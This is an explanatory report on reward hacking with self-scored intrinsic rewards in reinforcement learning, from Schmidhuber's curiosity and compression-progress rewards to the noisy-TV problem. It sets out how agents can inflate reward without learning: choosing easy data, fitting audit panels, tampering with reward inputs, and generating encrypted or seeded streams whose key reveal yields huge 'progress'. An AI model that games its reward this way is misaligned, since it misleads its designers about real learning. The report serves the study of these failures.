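# Reward hacking through self-scored intrinsic rewards: how an agent paid for its own predictions can raise its reward without learning

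## Rewards that an agent computes for itself

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the *agent*, by trial and error. The agent acts in an *environment*, such as a game or a warehouse, and after each action it receives an observation and a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward. The reward usually comes from the task, such as a point for winning a game and nothing for losing. An *intrinsic reward* is instead one that the agent computes from its own model or experience. For example, a game-playing program might give itself a bonus whenever it fails to predict the next video frame.

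Many intrinsic rewards are also *self-scored*, meaning that they depend on data, predictions or grades that the agent produces or selects. The agent can raise such a reward by learning, as its designer intended. It can also raise the reward by steering towards material that scores well, without getting better at anything.

### Why designers add them

Task rewards are often rare. Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a reward *sparse* when it is zero for almost every state and action. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives two typical cases: a maze that gives a reward only at the exit, and a robot arm that must complete a long sequence of movements before it receives any reward. Random actions seldom earn these rewards, and until they do, the agent has nothing to learn from.

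The common remedy is to add a second term:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

where β is a weight that the designer sets. One of the simplest intrinsic terms counts visits. It pays 1/√N on the Nth visit to a state, so the first visit earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1, and the agent drifts towards places it has not been. Some designers drop the task reward altogether and let the agent explore on the intrinsic term alone.

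Adding a reward term that looks harmless can change what the agent learns to do. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which may learn to touch it, step away and touch it again instead of trying to win. A known fix for bonuses of this kind is to assign each state a value and make the bonus the new state's value minus the old one's. Stepping away from the ball then loses as much reward as returning gains, so repeating the loop adds nothing to the total. The formula needs a small correction with discounting, where later rewards count for less.

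Most of the intrinsic rewards relevant to this report depend on a *predictive model*, the part of the agent that forecasts what it will observe next. An agent that earns reward from its predictions needs such a model, although the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists a model of the environment as an optional component of reinforcement learning.

### Log loss

The usual rule for scoring a forecast is *log loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. A lower score is better. If the logarithm is base 2, the loss is measured in bits.

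Suppose a weather forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.5 and it rains. Her penalty is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. The next day she gives rain a probability of 0.8 and it rains again, so her penalty is −log₂ 0.8 = 0.32 bits. If the second day had stayed dry, an outcome to which she gave a probability of 0.2, her penalty would have been 2.32 bits. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that the number of bits is also the amount of information the event carries for someone who held that forecast. When an event she thought certain happens, she gains no information and her penalty is zero.

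Log loss is attractive as a basis for reward because it is *strictly proper*. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) defines this to mean that a forecaster who believes an event has probability p gets her best expected score only by reporting p. Suppose it rains on 80% of days. If she says 0.8 every day, her average loss is 0.72 bits a day. Saying 0.5 raises it to 1 bit, and saying 0.99 raises it to 1.34 bits because her loss on the rare dry days is so large. If the days have no further pattern to find, the remaining 0.72 bits come from the randomness of the weather, and she can't remove them by studying more.

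But the guarantee assumes that the event has already been chosen. If a forecaster is asked about rain tomorrow in a particular town, it does best by forecasting honestly, but the guarantee doesn't cover who chooses the town.

### Where the scoring happens

Suppose the forecaster's region has a desert town, where it rains on one day in a hundred, and a coastal town, where it rains on half the days, and she knows both rates exactly. Her expected loss is 0.08 bits a day in the desert and 1 bit a day on the coast, so she averages 0.54 bits if she divides her time evenly. If she moves to the desert for good, her average drops to 0.08 bits, even though she has learned nothing more about the weather.

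What fell was her loss on her *stream*, the sequence of observations that an agent meets and that its own actions help to select. Her loss on a fixed *target distribution*, which she does not choose, stayed where it was. If the target is a random day in a town picked by coin toss, she scores 0.54 bits on it before the move and 0.54 after. The model's expected loss on the target distribution is its *true loss*. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant*, write it as

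E(θ) = the average of ℓ(θ, z) over examples z from Q

where θ is the current state of the model, ℓ is the loss on one example and Q is the target distribution. "True performance" means performance on Q throughout, and it improves only when E(θ) falls.

Computing E(θ) exactly requires knowing Q in full. In practice, an experimenter draws a finite sample of n examples from Q, called a *test panel*, and averages the loss over them. Mittal and Gupta call this an audit. For the forecaster, the panel might be 200 days set aside from old records. The panel's average estimates the true loss, with some error due to chance. For example, 110 of the 200 days might come from the desert. This error is a minor problem for a model that has had no contact with the panel. But a model that has had the chance to fit the 200 days can lower its panel loss by learning their accidental features, which don't help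 it predict any other day.

Linke, Ady and colleagues (2019), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, built a small testbed that shows how an agent's intrinsic reward can differ greatly from the experimenters' objective. At each step the agent picks one of N quantities to predict and sees one noisy sample of it, and only that predictor learns. The experimenters want to lower the error between each prediction and the true mean of its quantity, averaged over all N predictors. The agent never sees that error, so it computes an intrinsic reward from its learners' own statistics, in the hope that raising the reward will lower the error. Linke and colleagues compared 14 intrinsic rewards and found that simple ones based on the amount of learning could produce sensible behaviour, provided that each predictor slowed its own learning when progress was no longer possible.

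### What the reward pays for

After choosing where to score the model, a designer must decide what to reward. The oldest choice is prediction error. Murphy gives the standard formula, −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the next state. This is log loss, which a forecaster tries to minimize, used as a reward. The reasoning is that the agent still has something to learn wherever it predicts badly. This fails wherever the unpredictability is permanent. Even a perfect forecaster has a log loss of 1 bit on each toss of a fair coin, so an agent rewarded for its log loss can keep collecting reward forever by tossing coins. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static.

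*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) proves that this failure occurs in a simple environment. The environment is a machine with an alarm that may ring once, after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between inspecting the machine and playing with it. Only inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but it leaves a display switched off afterwards. Play keeps the display running, and it shows random digits and colours by a rule that the agent already knows. If the reward is surprise and later rewards count for less than earlier ones, at whatever rate, the policies that earn the most are exactly those that skip inspection. A bonus for rarely seen observations leads to the same choice if the agent collects it over 64 steps or more. Better training would not help, because these results describe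 the best possible policy under each reward.

Rewarding improvement partly fixes this. The agent earns the loss before an update minus the loss after it. If the forecaster raises her probability of rain from 0.5 to 0.8 on a day when it rains, the improvement is 1 − 0.32 = 0.68 bits. She earns nothing by tossing a coin she already knows to be fair, however many times she tosses it, because her predictions can't improve. Hou and colleagues use a reward of this type for agents that predict images, with the logarithm of the squared error in place of log loss. A second network estimates how large the previous model's error would have been, and the agent earns the difference. Murphy describes a related reward, information gain, which measures how far an update moves the model's predictions. Viteri and colleagues show that information gain favours every strictly more informative policy when there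 are finitely many possible worlds and the agent adds up its gains without discounting, but they also found information-gain objectives that a less informative policy could maximize.

Language models brought a different kind of intrinsic reward, based on *confidence* or *agreement*. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rewards that a language model generates entirely from itself, with no answer key. Certainty-based rewards favor outputs to which the model assigns high probability. Ensemble-based methods have the model answer the same question many times and reward each answer that matches the majority. Both rely on the assumption that a confident or popular answer is more likely to be correct, which is often reasonable but sometimes wrong.

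One confidence reward is minus the entropy of the forecast, where entropy is the loss that the forecaster herself expects. If she gives a fair coin a 0.5 chance of heads, her reward is −1. If she says 0.99, her reward rises to −0.08, although her average loss on the coin has grown from 1 bit to 3.33 bits. Unlike error and improvement rewards, a pure confidence reward doesn't compare the forecast with what happened.

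### Gaming and tampering

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes *reward hacking* as behaviour that maximizes a stand-in for the real objective while degrading or bypassing that objective. It is a case of *Goodhart's law*, which *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) quotes in its familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Wang and colleagues also report a stricter formal definition, which requires true performance to fall. The looser definition is the useful one for self-scored rewards, because if the reward rises while the true loss stays the same, the reward has already stopped being evidence of learning.

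An agent can raise its reward without learning even if it leaves the scoring intact. A forecaster who moves to the desert, where the weather is easy to predict, games her measure in this way, since each day is scored correctly but she has chosen which days are scored. *Tampering* is interference with the measuring device. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as improper influence on the process that produces the reward, and they explicitly exclude gaming. An agent may tamper with the reward function itself, for instance by exploiting a bug in a video game that lets a player run arbitrary code and so rewrite the score. It may also tamper with the information that the function receives. In an experiment in Metoyer's *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), an agent could press a button that reset the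 internal "needs" used to compute its reward. Usage varies, and Wang and colleagues count tampering as one kind of reward hacking.

Self-scored rewards make gaming and tampering harder to tell apart than usual, because the agent routinely supplies part of the input to its own reward. A workable distinction is to count choosing what to observe or say as gaming, and altering the panel or the recorded scores as tampering. A locked drawer prevents tampering, but it doesn't stop a forecaster from gaming a reward that depends on the days she picks, and it may not be enough against one who hears her panel score after every change to her method.

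Over T updates, the model goes from θ₀ to θ_T and the agent collects a total reward of r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. The model's true improvement is the fall in its true loss, E(θ₀) − E(θ_T). Mittal and Gupta, who proved a result for one particular reward in June 2026, ask when the total reward can exceed the true improvement, and by how much. For every self-scored reward since 1991, we can likewise ask when a high total guarantees that the true loss has fallen by nearly as much, and when the total can keep growing while the true loss does not fall at all.

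## 1991 to 2008: from paying for error to paying for improvement

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990, started with a very simple self-scored reward. In the design he published as *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991), a neural network called the predictor forecasts what the agent will observe next. A second component, the controller, chooses the actions and earns the predictor's error as its reward:

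r = distance between the predicted next observation and the actual one

When this scheme works, the controller seeks out something the predictor gets wrong, the predictor learns it, the reward there disappears, and the controller moves on. Schmidhuber later wrote in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) that the scheme "implicitly and optimistically assumed" that the predictor would improve wherever its error was high.

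### Noise that pays for ever

*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) describes a small world in which training can't always reduce prediction error. The world is a grid of 30 × 30 cells, each with a screen of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell always shows the same picture, which a model can learn. In the right half, the pixels change at random on every visit. The best forecast for a random pixel is halfway between black and white, which misses by 0.5, so the error over 200 pixels is √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, and training can't lower it further. On the left, the error falls towards zero as the model learns, and the reward falls with it, so an agent rewarded for its prediction error gets more reward on the right.

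The agent in the experiment soon moved there. By step 15,000 of 35,000, it spent essentially no time in the left half. Bhaskara and Wang scored its model on all 450 learnable cells, whether or not the agent visited them, so the score is a true loss. The loss ended at 7.11, about the same as an untrained model's. The model's error had been about 7 on nearly every step the agent took, and the agent's reward had stayed high throughout.

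Prediction error can be permanent because the data are random or, as Schmidhuber adds, because the predictor has computational limits. His example is the decimal digits of π. A short program computes them all, but a learner that only tracks the statistics of recent digits can't beat guessing. To that learner, a screen showing the digits of π is as unpredictable as static.

The problem returned with the neural-network agents of the 2010s. Hou and colleagues describe a well-known attempt to avoid it, the curiosity module of Pathak and colleagues (2017), which computes its prediction error on learned features instead of raw pixels. The features capture the parts of the environment that the agent can control, so they should exclude leaves blowing in the wind. They do not exclude a television with a remote control, because the picture depends on what the agent does. Burda and colleagues (2018)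 studied an agent that could change the channel on such a television.

Hou and colleagues later measured how much damage noise of this kind does. They used a standard task in which a car moves back and forth in a valley, divided its possible positions and speeds into 100 bins, and counted how many an agent visited. They also tested a version with an added control that froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers. Agents with Pathak's type of curiosity visited 90.9% of the bins without this control and 12.8% with it. For agents using a reward that Burda and colleagues had proposed, the error in imitating a fixed random network, coverage fell from 45.5% to 28.0%. These are averages over five runs. The drop reflects how strongly the noise attracted each agent, since the car didn't move while the control was on.

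### Paying for the fall in error

Schmidhuber published a fix in the same year as the original design. The system in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) seeks situations where experience has taught it to expect that it will learn something. One of its networks forecasts how much the predictor will change. Noise gives the predictor wildly varying targets, but in the long run these barely change its parameters, and the forecasting network can learn this. The controller then gets little reward for returning to the noise.

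Bhaskara and Wang test the simplest version of the idea, in which the agent's reward is the fall in error on the observation that its model has just trained on. This is much better than rewarding error, but the agent can still collect reward without learning, and this flaw matters for any reward of this type. Most learning programs adjust a little after every observation, even when there is nothing left to learn. Suppose a program predicting a fair coin gives heads a probability of 0.5, sees heads and moves to 0.6. Its loss on that toss drops from 1 bit to 0.74, so its reward is 0.26. The next toss is tails, to which it now gives 0.4, and it moves back to 0.5. Its loss on that toss drops from 1.32 bits to 1, so its reward is 0.32. After two tosses it has collected 0.58 bits of reward, and its prediction is back where it began. It can repeat this for as long as it keeps reacting to the coin.

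In the grid world, the agent with this reward finished with an error of 2.94 on the learnable cells, far below 7.11, but an agent moving at random reached 2.35. Bhaskara and Wang explain that a single update can greatly reduce the error on any cell, noisy or not. Two features of the test limit what can be concluded from this result. Random movement does well in an open grid where the learnable half is next to the starting point, and would do worse in a maze. The experimenters also replaced negative rewards with zero, so the agent was rewarded when its error fell by chance but was not penalized when its error rose by chance.

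Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) reduced the noise by averaging. Their reward compares the error over a recent stretch of time with the error over an earlier one. Linke and colleagues, who included it in their comparison, write it as

r = | average squared error in the earlier window − average squared error in the recent window |

A coin produces about the same average error in both windows, so predicting it earns almost no reward if the windows are long enough. Because this form of the reward uses an absolute value, the agent earns as much when its error rises as when it falls. The two windows also contain different observations, so a forecaster who moved from the coast to the desert between them would earn a reward without learning anything. Linke and colleagues avoid this by keeping separate windows for each quantity that the agent predicts.

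### Learners that know when to stop

The simplest problem in Linke and colleagues' testbed has four quantities to predict. One is constant, one drifts slowly, and two vary randomly around a fixed average. A sensible agent samples all four, drops the constant one almost at once, drops the two noisy ones when it has learned their averages, and spends most of its time on the drifting one because there is always something new to learn about it.

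The two-window reward rarely produced this behaviour. Linke and colleagues tried twelve combinations of window length and spacing. Only one, with windows of about 1,000 samples, worked with predictors that correct a fixed fraction of each error. None worked with predictors that adjust their own learning rate. A predictor that tracks a drifting quantity well has a small, steady error, so the error is similar in both windows and the reward vanishes, even though the prediction would become inaccurate if the agent stopped sampling.

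Other rewards pay for the *amount of learning*, meaning how far an update moves the model, whether or not the move is an improvement. The simplest is the change in the predictor's weight:

r = α × | prediction error |

where α is the fraction of the error that the predictor corrects. If α is fixed, this is just the 1991 error reward multiplied by a constant, and the noisy pair duly captured the agent. Linke and colleagues then let each predictor set its own α with an existing method called Autostep. It lowers α when the errors keep changing sign, as they do around a noisy average, and keeps α high when successive errors point the same way, as they do when a quantity drifts. Updates on the noisy pair shrank, the reward shrank with them, and the agent moved on to the drifting quantity.

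With these self-adjusting predictors, which Linke and colleagues call *introspective*, the weight-change reward gave the lowest error of all, 0.108, compared with 0.124 for the two-window reward and 0.292 for squared prediction error. The first two errors are close, and four quantities are too few to distinguish clearly between good rewards. Each result is also a best case, because the experimenters chose the reward's settings using the true error, which an agent on its own would not have access to.

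A reward for weight change depends partly on the learning rule, because it does not measure whether the model got better. It is useful only if the predictor's weights change when there is reason to change them and otherwise stay the same. An agent with a badly tuned rule would receive reward for changing its weights without improving its predictions.

### Compression progress

Schmidhuber's 2008 paper gives the idea of paying for improvement its most general form. The agent stores everything it observes. It also maintains a compressor, a program that encodes this history in as few bits as it can. Prediction and compression are closely related here, because a model that gives an event probability q can encode it in about −log₂ q bits. The model's total log loss on the history is therefore roughly the length of the encoded history. When the compressor improves, the agent earns the number of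 bits saved:

r = C(old compressor, history) − C(new compressor, history)

where C is the cost in bits. Schmidhuber insists that both compressors work on the same data, namely the whole history so far, which removes the difficulty with windows.

Suppose the forecaster has recorded ten days, eight of them rainy. If she gives rain a probability of 0.5, each day takes 1 bit to encode and the whole record takes 10. If she gives it a probability of 0.8, each rainy day takes 0.32 bits and each dry day 2.32, for a total of 7.22. Changing her forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 gives her a reward of 2.78 bits.

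The compressed size also has to include the compressor itself. Otherwise a program could store 200 coin tosses, encode them in zero bits and be credited with saving 200 bits. It would have saved nothing, because storing the tosses makes the program 200 bits longer. Schmidhuber's basic measure includes the compressor by defining C as the length of a program that reproduces the entire history. A second version adds the logarithm of the program's running time, so halving the time reduces the total by one bit.

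Schmidhuber uses two agents with cameras to illustrate which experiences earn no reward. One always stays in the dark, so its history is highly compressible and soon fully predictable, leaving nothing more to compress. The other faces a screen of white noise, which is full of information in the usual technical sense but can't be compressed. Both histories are boring because neither allows further progress. He writes, "Neither the arbitrary nor the fully predictable is truly novel or surprising". He calls data *beautiful* to an observer who can describe it briefly, and *interesting* while that description is getting shorter. A song heard ten times in a row may still be beautiful but no longer interesting, and one with a completely unfamiliar rhythm may be too irregular to become interesting.

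The argument works for an agent whose compressor has settled, but it is less secure for one still reacting to noise, as an identity from Bhaskara and Wang shows. If an agent is rewarded after every update for the fall in its error on its whole history, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones, most of the terms cancel. Each observation then contributes its error on arrival minus its error under the final model. In the two coin tosses above, the error on arrival was 1 bit for the heads and 1.32 bits for the tails. Under the final forecast of 0.5 it is 1 bit for each, so the total reward is 0.32 bits. That is less than the 0.58 bits from scoring each toss alone, but the program still gets it for making a poor forecast and then correcting it. This source of reward fades as the history grows, because one more toss is weak evidence against hundreds of earlier ones and so changes a good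 compressor's forecast less.

A larger problem is that compression progress measures improvement on the data the agent has already collected, which its own actions helped to select, rather than on the future data it should learn to predict. Schmidhuber explicitly assumes that, in realistic worlds, a better explanation of the past can only help to predict the future. This is plausible for an agent that explores widely, but it does not protect against one that arranges its own history to contain something to discover, for example by recording encrypted data and later revealing the key.

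In practice, testing two compressors on an entire lifetime of data can also take many time steps, so the reward may arrive long after the actions that produced it, and the agent must then work out which actions those were. If the agent rescores its history after every step, the total computation grows with the square of the number of steps. Schmidhuber left open how to measure progress accurately and with little computation.

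### Cheaper estimates of what remains to learn

Bhaskara and Wang offer one answer, based on their identity. An observation's total contribution is its error now minus its error at the end of training. The agent can't know the second number, so it trains a small extra network, the *critic*, to estimate it:

r = current error − the critic's estimate of the error that training will leave

The critic learns from the errors that remain just after each update. It estimates only how hard a cell is to predict, which is easier than predicting what the cell will show. In the grid, its estimate came within 5% of the true noise level after 400 steps. If it underestimates the error in a noisy cell, the reward there stays high, the agent keeps returning, and the data from each visit corrects the estimate. Both of Schmidhuber's 1991 ideas are special cases of this reward. Setting the estimate to zero gives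 the prediction-error reward, and setting it to the error just after the update gives the one-step improvement reward.

The table gives the results after 35,000 steps, averaged over five runs.

| What the agent earns | Final error on learnable cells | Time in learnable half, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 | about 0% |
| Bonus for rarely visited cells | 5.59 | 58.7% |
| One-step improvement | 2.94 | 32.2% |
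| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 | 42.6% |
| Error above a running average kept for each cell | 1.91 | 32.0% |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 | 70.9% |
| Error above the true noise level | 1.74 | 95.3% |

The critic did best among the methods that aren't given the noise level in advance. Bhaskara and Wang credit this to the time it spends among learnable cells, but the last column only partly supports that explanation. Late in training, the running-average version spent no more time there than the one-step improvement agent but learned far more, while the agent with the visit bonus spent most of its time there and learned little. The ranking of the rewards is clear in this grid, but the reason for it is less clear, and they have yet to test the method in larger environments.

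The critic's reward counts improvement that has not happened yet. An agent in front of a learnable screen earns the whole remaining gap on each visit, before its model has closed any of it. If the model stops learning, its errors after updates stay high, so the critic raises its estimate and the reward fades. How much the agent can collect in the meantime depends on how quickly the critic adapts.

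The method of Hou and colleagues, which uses a second network to estimate the previous model's error, stays closer to rewarding improvement. To justify the second network, they prove that subtracting two individual errors can give a negative reward even when the data was informative, and that using the expected earlier error avoids this. Their main theorem shows that, under assumptions that include independent bell-shaped noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero.

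This inequality sets a lower bound on the reward, so the agent is always rewarded for learning. Inferring progress from the reward would require an upper bound, which the inequality doesn't provide, so a large reward need not mean that the agent has learned a lot.

In the car experiment, the agent using this reward covered 76.5% of the bins without noise and 67.0% with it, the smallest drop of the seven methods. The second-best method under noise, which rewards disagreement among several models, fell from 91.2% to 61.0%. The gap between 67.0% and 61.0% could be chance, because there were only five runs and their results varied widely. However, four of the six other methods explored more than Hou and colleagues' agent when there was no noise.

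*Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a similar method in robotics. Its reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the current error and a slowly updated estimate of the usual error for that state and action. A high error therefore produces a large reward only when it is unusual for that state and action. The immediate aim was to keep a robot from favouring large movements merely because their effects are harder to predict.

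### Can an agent predict its own progress?

An agent rewarded for progress finds out how much progress a topic yields only after studying it. In *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) argue that a self-improving system needs an estimate beforehand, because it can't train on everything. They redefine interestingness as the compression progress an agent should expect from further effort, and ask how well past progress predicts it.

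Their model of discovery adds a new object to the agent's compressed history and tracks the length of the shortest program that reproduces both within a given running time. If the time limit is low, only long, crude programs qualify. As the limit rises, shorter programs become available and the length drops in steps, each of which is a discovery. They ask how likely another drop is for an agent that has followed this curve up to some point.

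The answer depends almost entirely on how recent the last drop was. Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the probability of another is about

2^(−s)

where s is the *stagnation length*, the distance from the last drop to the present limit. The formula is approximate, with an error factor that depends on the length of the data. Each extra unit of stagnation halves the chance, and ten units cut it about a thousandfold. The expected saving shrinks in the same way. The number and size of earlier drops hardly matter, whereas many practical systems choose what to study by the size of the latest gain.

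The result depends on a prior, an assumption about which data the world is likely to produce. Under one prior, the data comes from typing random symbols, and under another, from running randomly typed programs. The second gives more probability to data with hidden structure, so expected further progress is much greater, about 2,500 times as much if there are 100 bits between the current description length and the present limit. Under a third prior, which also penalizes long running times, expected progress is roughly zero.

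The theory measures the length of stagnation in bits of model complexity. Converting it to time requires the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest that any program of a given length can run before it halts. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that most of the resulting running times are physically impossible. They therefore checked the pattern on three simple kinds of computer by running every program up to a certain length for up to 100,000 steps each. This came to between about 34 million and 2.3 billion programs per kind of computer. The remaining progress again shrank as the time since the last gain grew. The results under the third prior were less pessimistic at these realistic running times.

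Even so, these programs are tiny, and a working agent would have to learn to forecast its own progress from experience. Herrmann and Schmidhuber list three reasons why this is hard. The agent may have nothing left to learn today from an object it learned from yesterday, so the correct forecast keeps changing. Finding out how much it can learn from an object may take a full training run. And when a model learns from many examples at once, it is hard to tell which ones lowered its loss. They also suspect that their formula considers too little of the past for subjects such as biology or the weather, where a long record of discoveries seems a good reason to expect more.

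It is safer to use a forecast like this to choose what to study than to use it as a reward. If a designer rewarded the agent for expected progress, the agent would receive the reward before saving any bits, and it would be drawn to the objects for which its forecasts were too high.

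## 2009 to 2011: the first exploits of compression progress

On 3 October 2009, Schmidhuber presented compression progress at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of artificial intelligence. The New Atlantis (2009), which covered the talk live, reported that he applied the idea to music, humour and caricature, and mentioned an artist who could draw President Obama's face in five lines. In each case, someone finds a shorter description of something people already care about.

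Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), raised an objection in the questions afterwards. In a 2016 talk, which MIRI's *AI Alignment* transcribes, he recalled telling Schmidhuber that an agent could earn the most reward by building a machine that scrambles a stream of bits with a secret key and later shows the agent that key.

Suppose a machine picks a secret key, encrypts a row of a million 1s with it and shows the agent the result. Without the key the result looks random, so the agent has to store it bit by bit. When the machine then reveals the key, the agent can replace the million bits with a short program that encrypts a row of 1s with that key, and it earns nearly a million bits of reward. The machine then picks a new key and starts again. The machine has to pick the keys because an agent that knew them in advance could have compressed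 the stream from the start.

Schmidhuber had argued that an agent gets no reward for observing white noise or darkness. The encrypted stream is white noise to the agent before it sees the key and as monotonous as darkness afterwards. The agent gets no reward in either state, but it gets a large reward for moving from the first to the second, and it can arrange this as often as it likes.

The trick works only if the agent can't find the key by itself. Wagner (2001), in *Perfect compression and true randomness*, had already described a suitable long file, generated from a 128-bit key with the standard encryption method AES. Its shortest description is the key plus a brief account of the method, but nobody can feasibly find the key unless AES is insecure. A computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

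### A million bits from a 20-bit seed

In 2009, Steve Rayhawk raised a similar objection with Moshe Looks, a researcher at Google. Looks published it with several replies in *Compression Progress, Pseudorandomness, & Hyperbolic Discounting* (2010). Rayhawk's version uses a pseudorandom number generator, a short program that expands a small number, the *seed*, into a long sequence that looks random. Here the seed has n bits and the sequence has 2ⁿ.

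With a 20-bit seed, the sequence has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 bits, and an agent that sees no pattern in it stores them all. The agent then reads the seed, which adds 20 bits and brings its stored history to 1,048,596 bits. Suppose the generator program is 2,000 bits long. The improved compressor needs only the seed and the generator, or 2,020 bits, so the agent earns a reward of 1,046,576. On the next round it already has the generator, so a new seed earns it the full 1,048,576, compared with 2.78 for the forecaster who worked out that it rains on eight days in ten.

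Each extra bit in the seed doubles the reward, so a 30-bit seed gives a reward of about a billion bits. But the exploit is fragile with seeds this short, because an agent could find the seed by testing every possible one against the start of the sequence. For a 20-bit seed, there are only about a million to test. This would take roughly 20 × 2²⁰, or 21 million, steps, which is only 20 for each bit the agent recorded. Wagner's 128-bit key makes the search infeasible, and the sequence doesn't have to be 2¹²⁸ bits long, since a million bits is enough.

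The agent could also earn the same reward without anyone revealing the key, by solving a puzzle it set itself. It could have the machine set all but 30 bits of the key to zero, record the stream, and then search for the remaining 30 bits.

### What the rewards add up to

Neither Looks nor Schmidhuber works out the total that an agent can earn in this way, but it follows from Schmidhuber's reward in a few lines. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits that compressor p needs for history h. Suppose one observation extends the history from h to h′, and the agent then replaces its compressor p with p′. Its reward is

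r = C(p, h′) − C(p′, h′)

The *arrival cost* of the observation is the number of extra bits that the old compressor needs for it:

a = C(p, h′) − C(p, h)

Substituting this into the reward gives

r = a + C(p, h) − C(p′, h′)

So each reward is the arrival cost, plus the cost of the history before the step, minus its cost after the step. The cost after one step is also the cost before the next, so these terms cancel when the agent adds up its rewards:

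total reward = sum of arrival costs − final cost of the whole history + starting cost

The starting length is a constant, the size of the compressor before the agent has seen anything. The sum assumes that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. It extends the identity from Bhaskara and Wang from prediction errors to any length in bits, including that of the compressor itself. The forecaster's ten days took 10 bits to encode as they arrived and 7.22 under her final forecast, so she earned 2.78 bits.

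The agent therefore gains most from data that take many bits to encode when they arrive and few bits later. If it can always fall back on storing the raw data, it needs at most about one bit to encode each recorded bit on arrival, so it can't earn much more than one bit of reward per recorded bit. Encrypted data come very close to that limit. So Yudkowsky was right that they give roughly the maximum reward, and no scientific discovery about the same amount of data could earn the agent noticeably more.

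The total reward is also unbounded, because the agent can always record another million bits. With a fixed loss, which Mittal and Gupta use, the total could never exceed the initial loss. Discounting would make the total finite here too, but the exploit would still earn more than honest learning if the agent received the key soon after the data.

Apart from the constant, the total is close to what learning theorists call *regret*, which is the loss a forecaster incurred while predicting minus the loss she would have incurred with hindsight. Designers of learning algorithms usually try to keep regret small, but an agent that maximizes compression progress has a reason to make it large.

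Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest estimating the combined description length of a model and its training data from the area under the training loss curve, which is the sum of the model's losses on each example as it arrives. Where this estimate is accurate, the summed losses and the final description length nearly cancel, and the agent earns little reward. For Rayhawk's sequence, the estimate would be about a million bits, while the true figure is 2,020.

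### Can a different measure of cost stop it?

Looks points out that the size of the reward depends on whether the agent counts computing time as well as program length. If it counts only length, learning the seed saves nothing. A short program can store the first 20 or so bits of the sequence, try every seed until one reproduces them, and then print the rest. Those bits take up as much room as the seed would.

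Schmidhuber's other measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time, gives the agent a small reward for learning the seed. Ignoring the fixed length of the programs, the search takes 20 bits for the start of the sequence plus log₂ of 21 million steps, for a total of 44.3 bits. Once the agent has the seed, the total is 40 bits, with 20 for the seed and 20 for the logarithm of the time it takes to print a million bits. The reward is therefore 4.3 bits, and in general it is about log₂ n.

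This gain is small partly because Rayhawk's sequence is so long relative to its seed that printing it takes a good part of the time the search would take. With a 128-bit key and a million-bit sequence, the search takes about 2¹³⁵ steps, for a total of 128 + 135 = 263 bits, and the key reduces that total to 128 + 20 = 148. The agent then earns 115 bits, and it can earn roughly the same again with the next key. That is still thousands of times less than a million bits, so the reply holds with these numbers too, although the gain is no longer logarithmic.

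Both calculations assume the agent can run a search that may be beyond its means. An agent that can't try 2¹²⁸ keys stores the million bits one by one, then compresses away nearly all of them when the key arrives, whichever measure it uses. Looks concedes this. The principle is meant for agents "too resource-constrained to brute-force random seeds", and those agents remain exposed. Giving the agent unlimited computing power wouldn't solve the problem, because compression progress depends on the agent's limits. A compressor that had already weighed every possible explanation would never need to change, so the agent would earn no reward.

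Looks therefore suggests weighting compression progress by the importance of the data. Progress on a pseudorandom sequence would earn no reward, while progress on books or pictures of faces would. This blocks the trick in its original form, but someone has to decide which data are important, and the agent's compressor can't make that judgement. The agent might also be able to repeat the trick with data weighted as important, for example by arranging to see a long series of drawn faces whose proportions come from a seed. The designer would then have to define an important picture of a face, which is harder than recognizing one. Looks calls the weighted principle less elegant but perhaps more practical.

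### Real learning about worthless data

The agent has learned something. Once it has the key, it can reproduce a million bits that it previously had to store, and its score is genuine. If the designer's aim were to compress the agent's history, as the formula specifies, the designer would have no reason to object.

But each stream uses a different key, so what the agent learns about one stream doesn't help it with the next or with anything else. It can reuse only its knowledge of the 2,000-bit generator, which it learns in the first round. If the target distribution is tomorrow's weather, the agent's true loss on it is the same after a thousand keys as before the first. Every round after the first raises the agent's reward without changing its true loss, which is reward hacking in the looser sense of the term.

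Schmidhuber's assumption that explaining the past helps to predict the future is reasonable for data that arise independently of the agent, but it fails for data that the agent produces in order to explain them. A real encrypted message can be worth breaking for its contents, but here the agent arranged for the message to be there, and it contains only a row of 1s.

Looks raised a different objection, that such progress would bore most people. This counts against Schmidhuber's claim to have explained human curiosity, art and humour, but it matters less to an engineer, who might accept a curious machine with interests unlike ours. The engineer's problem is that the agent could spend its whole life making such progress without ever exploring the world.

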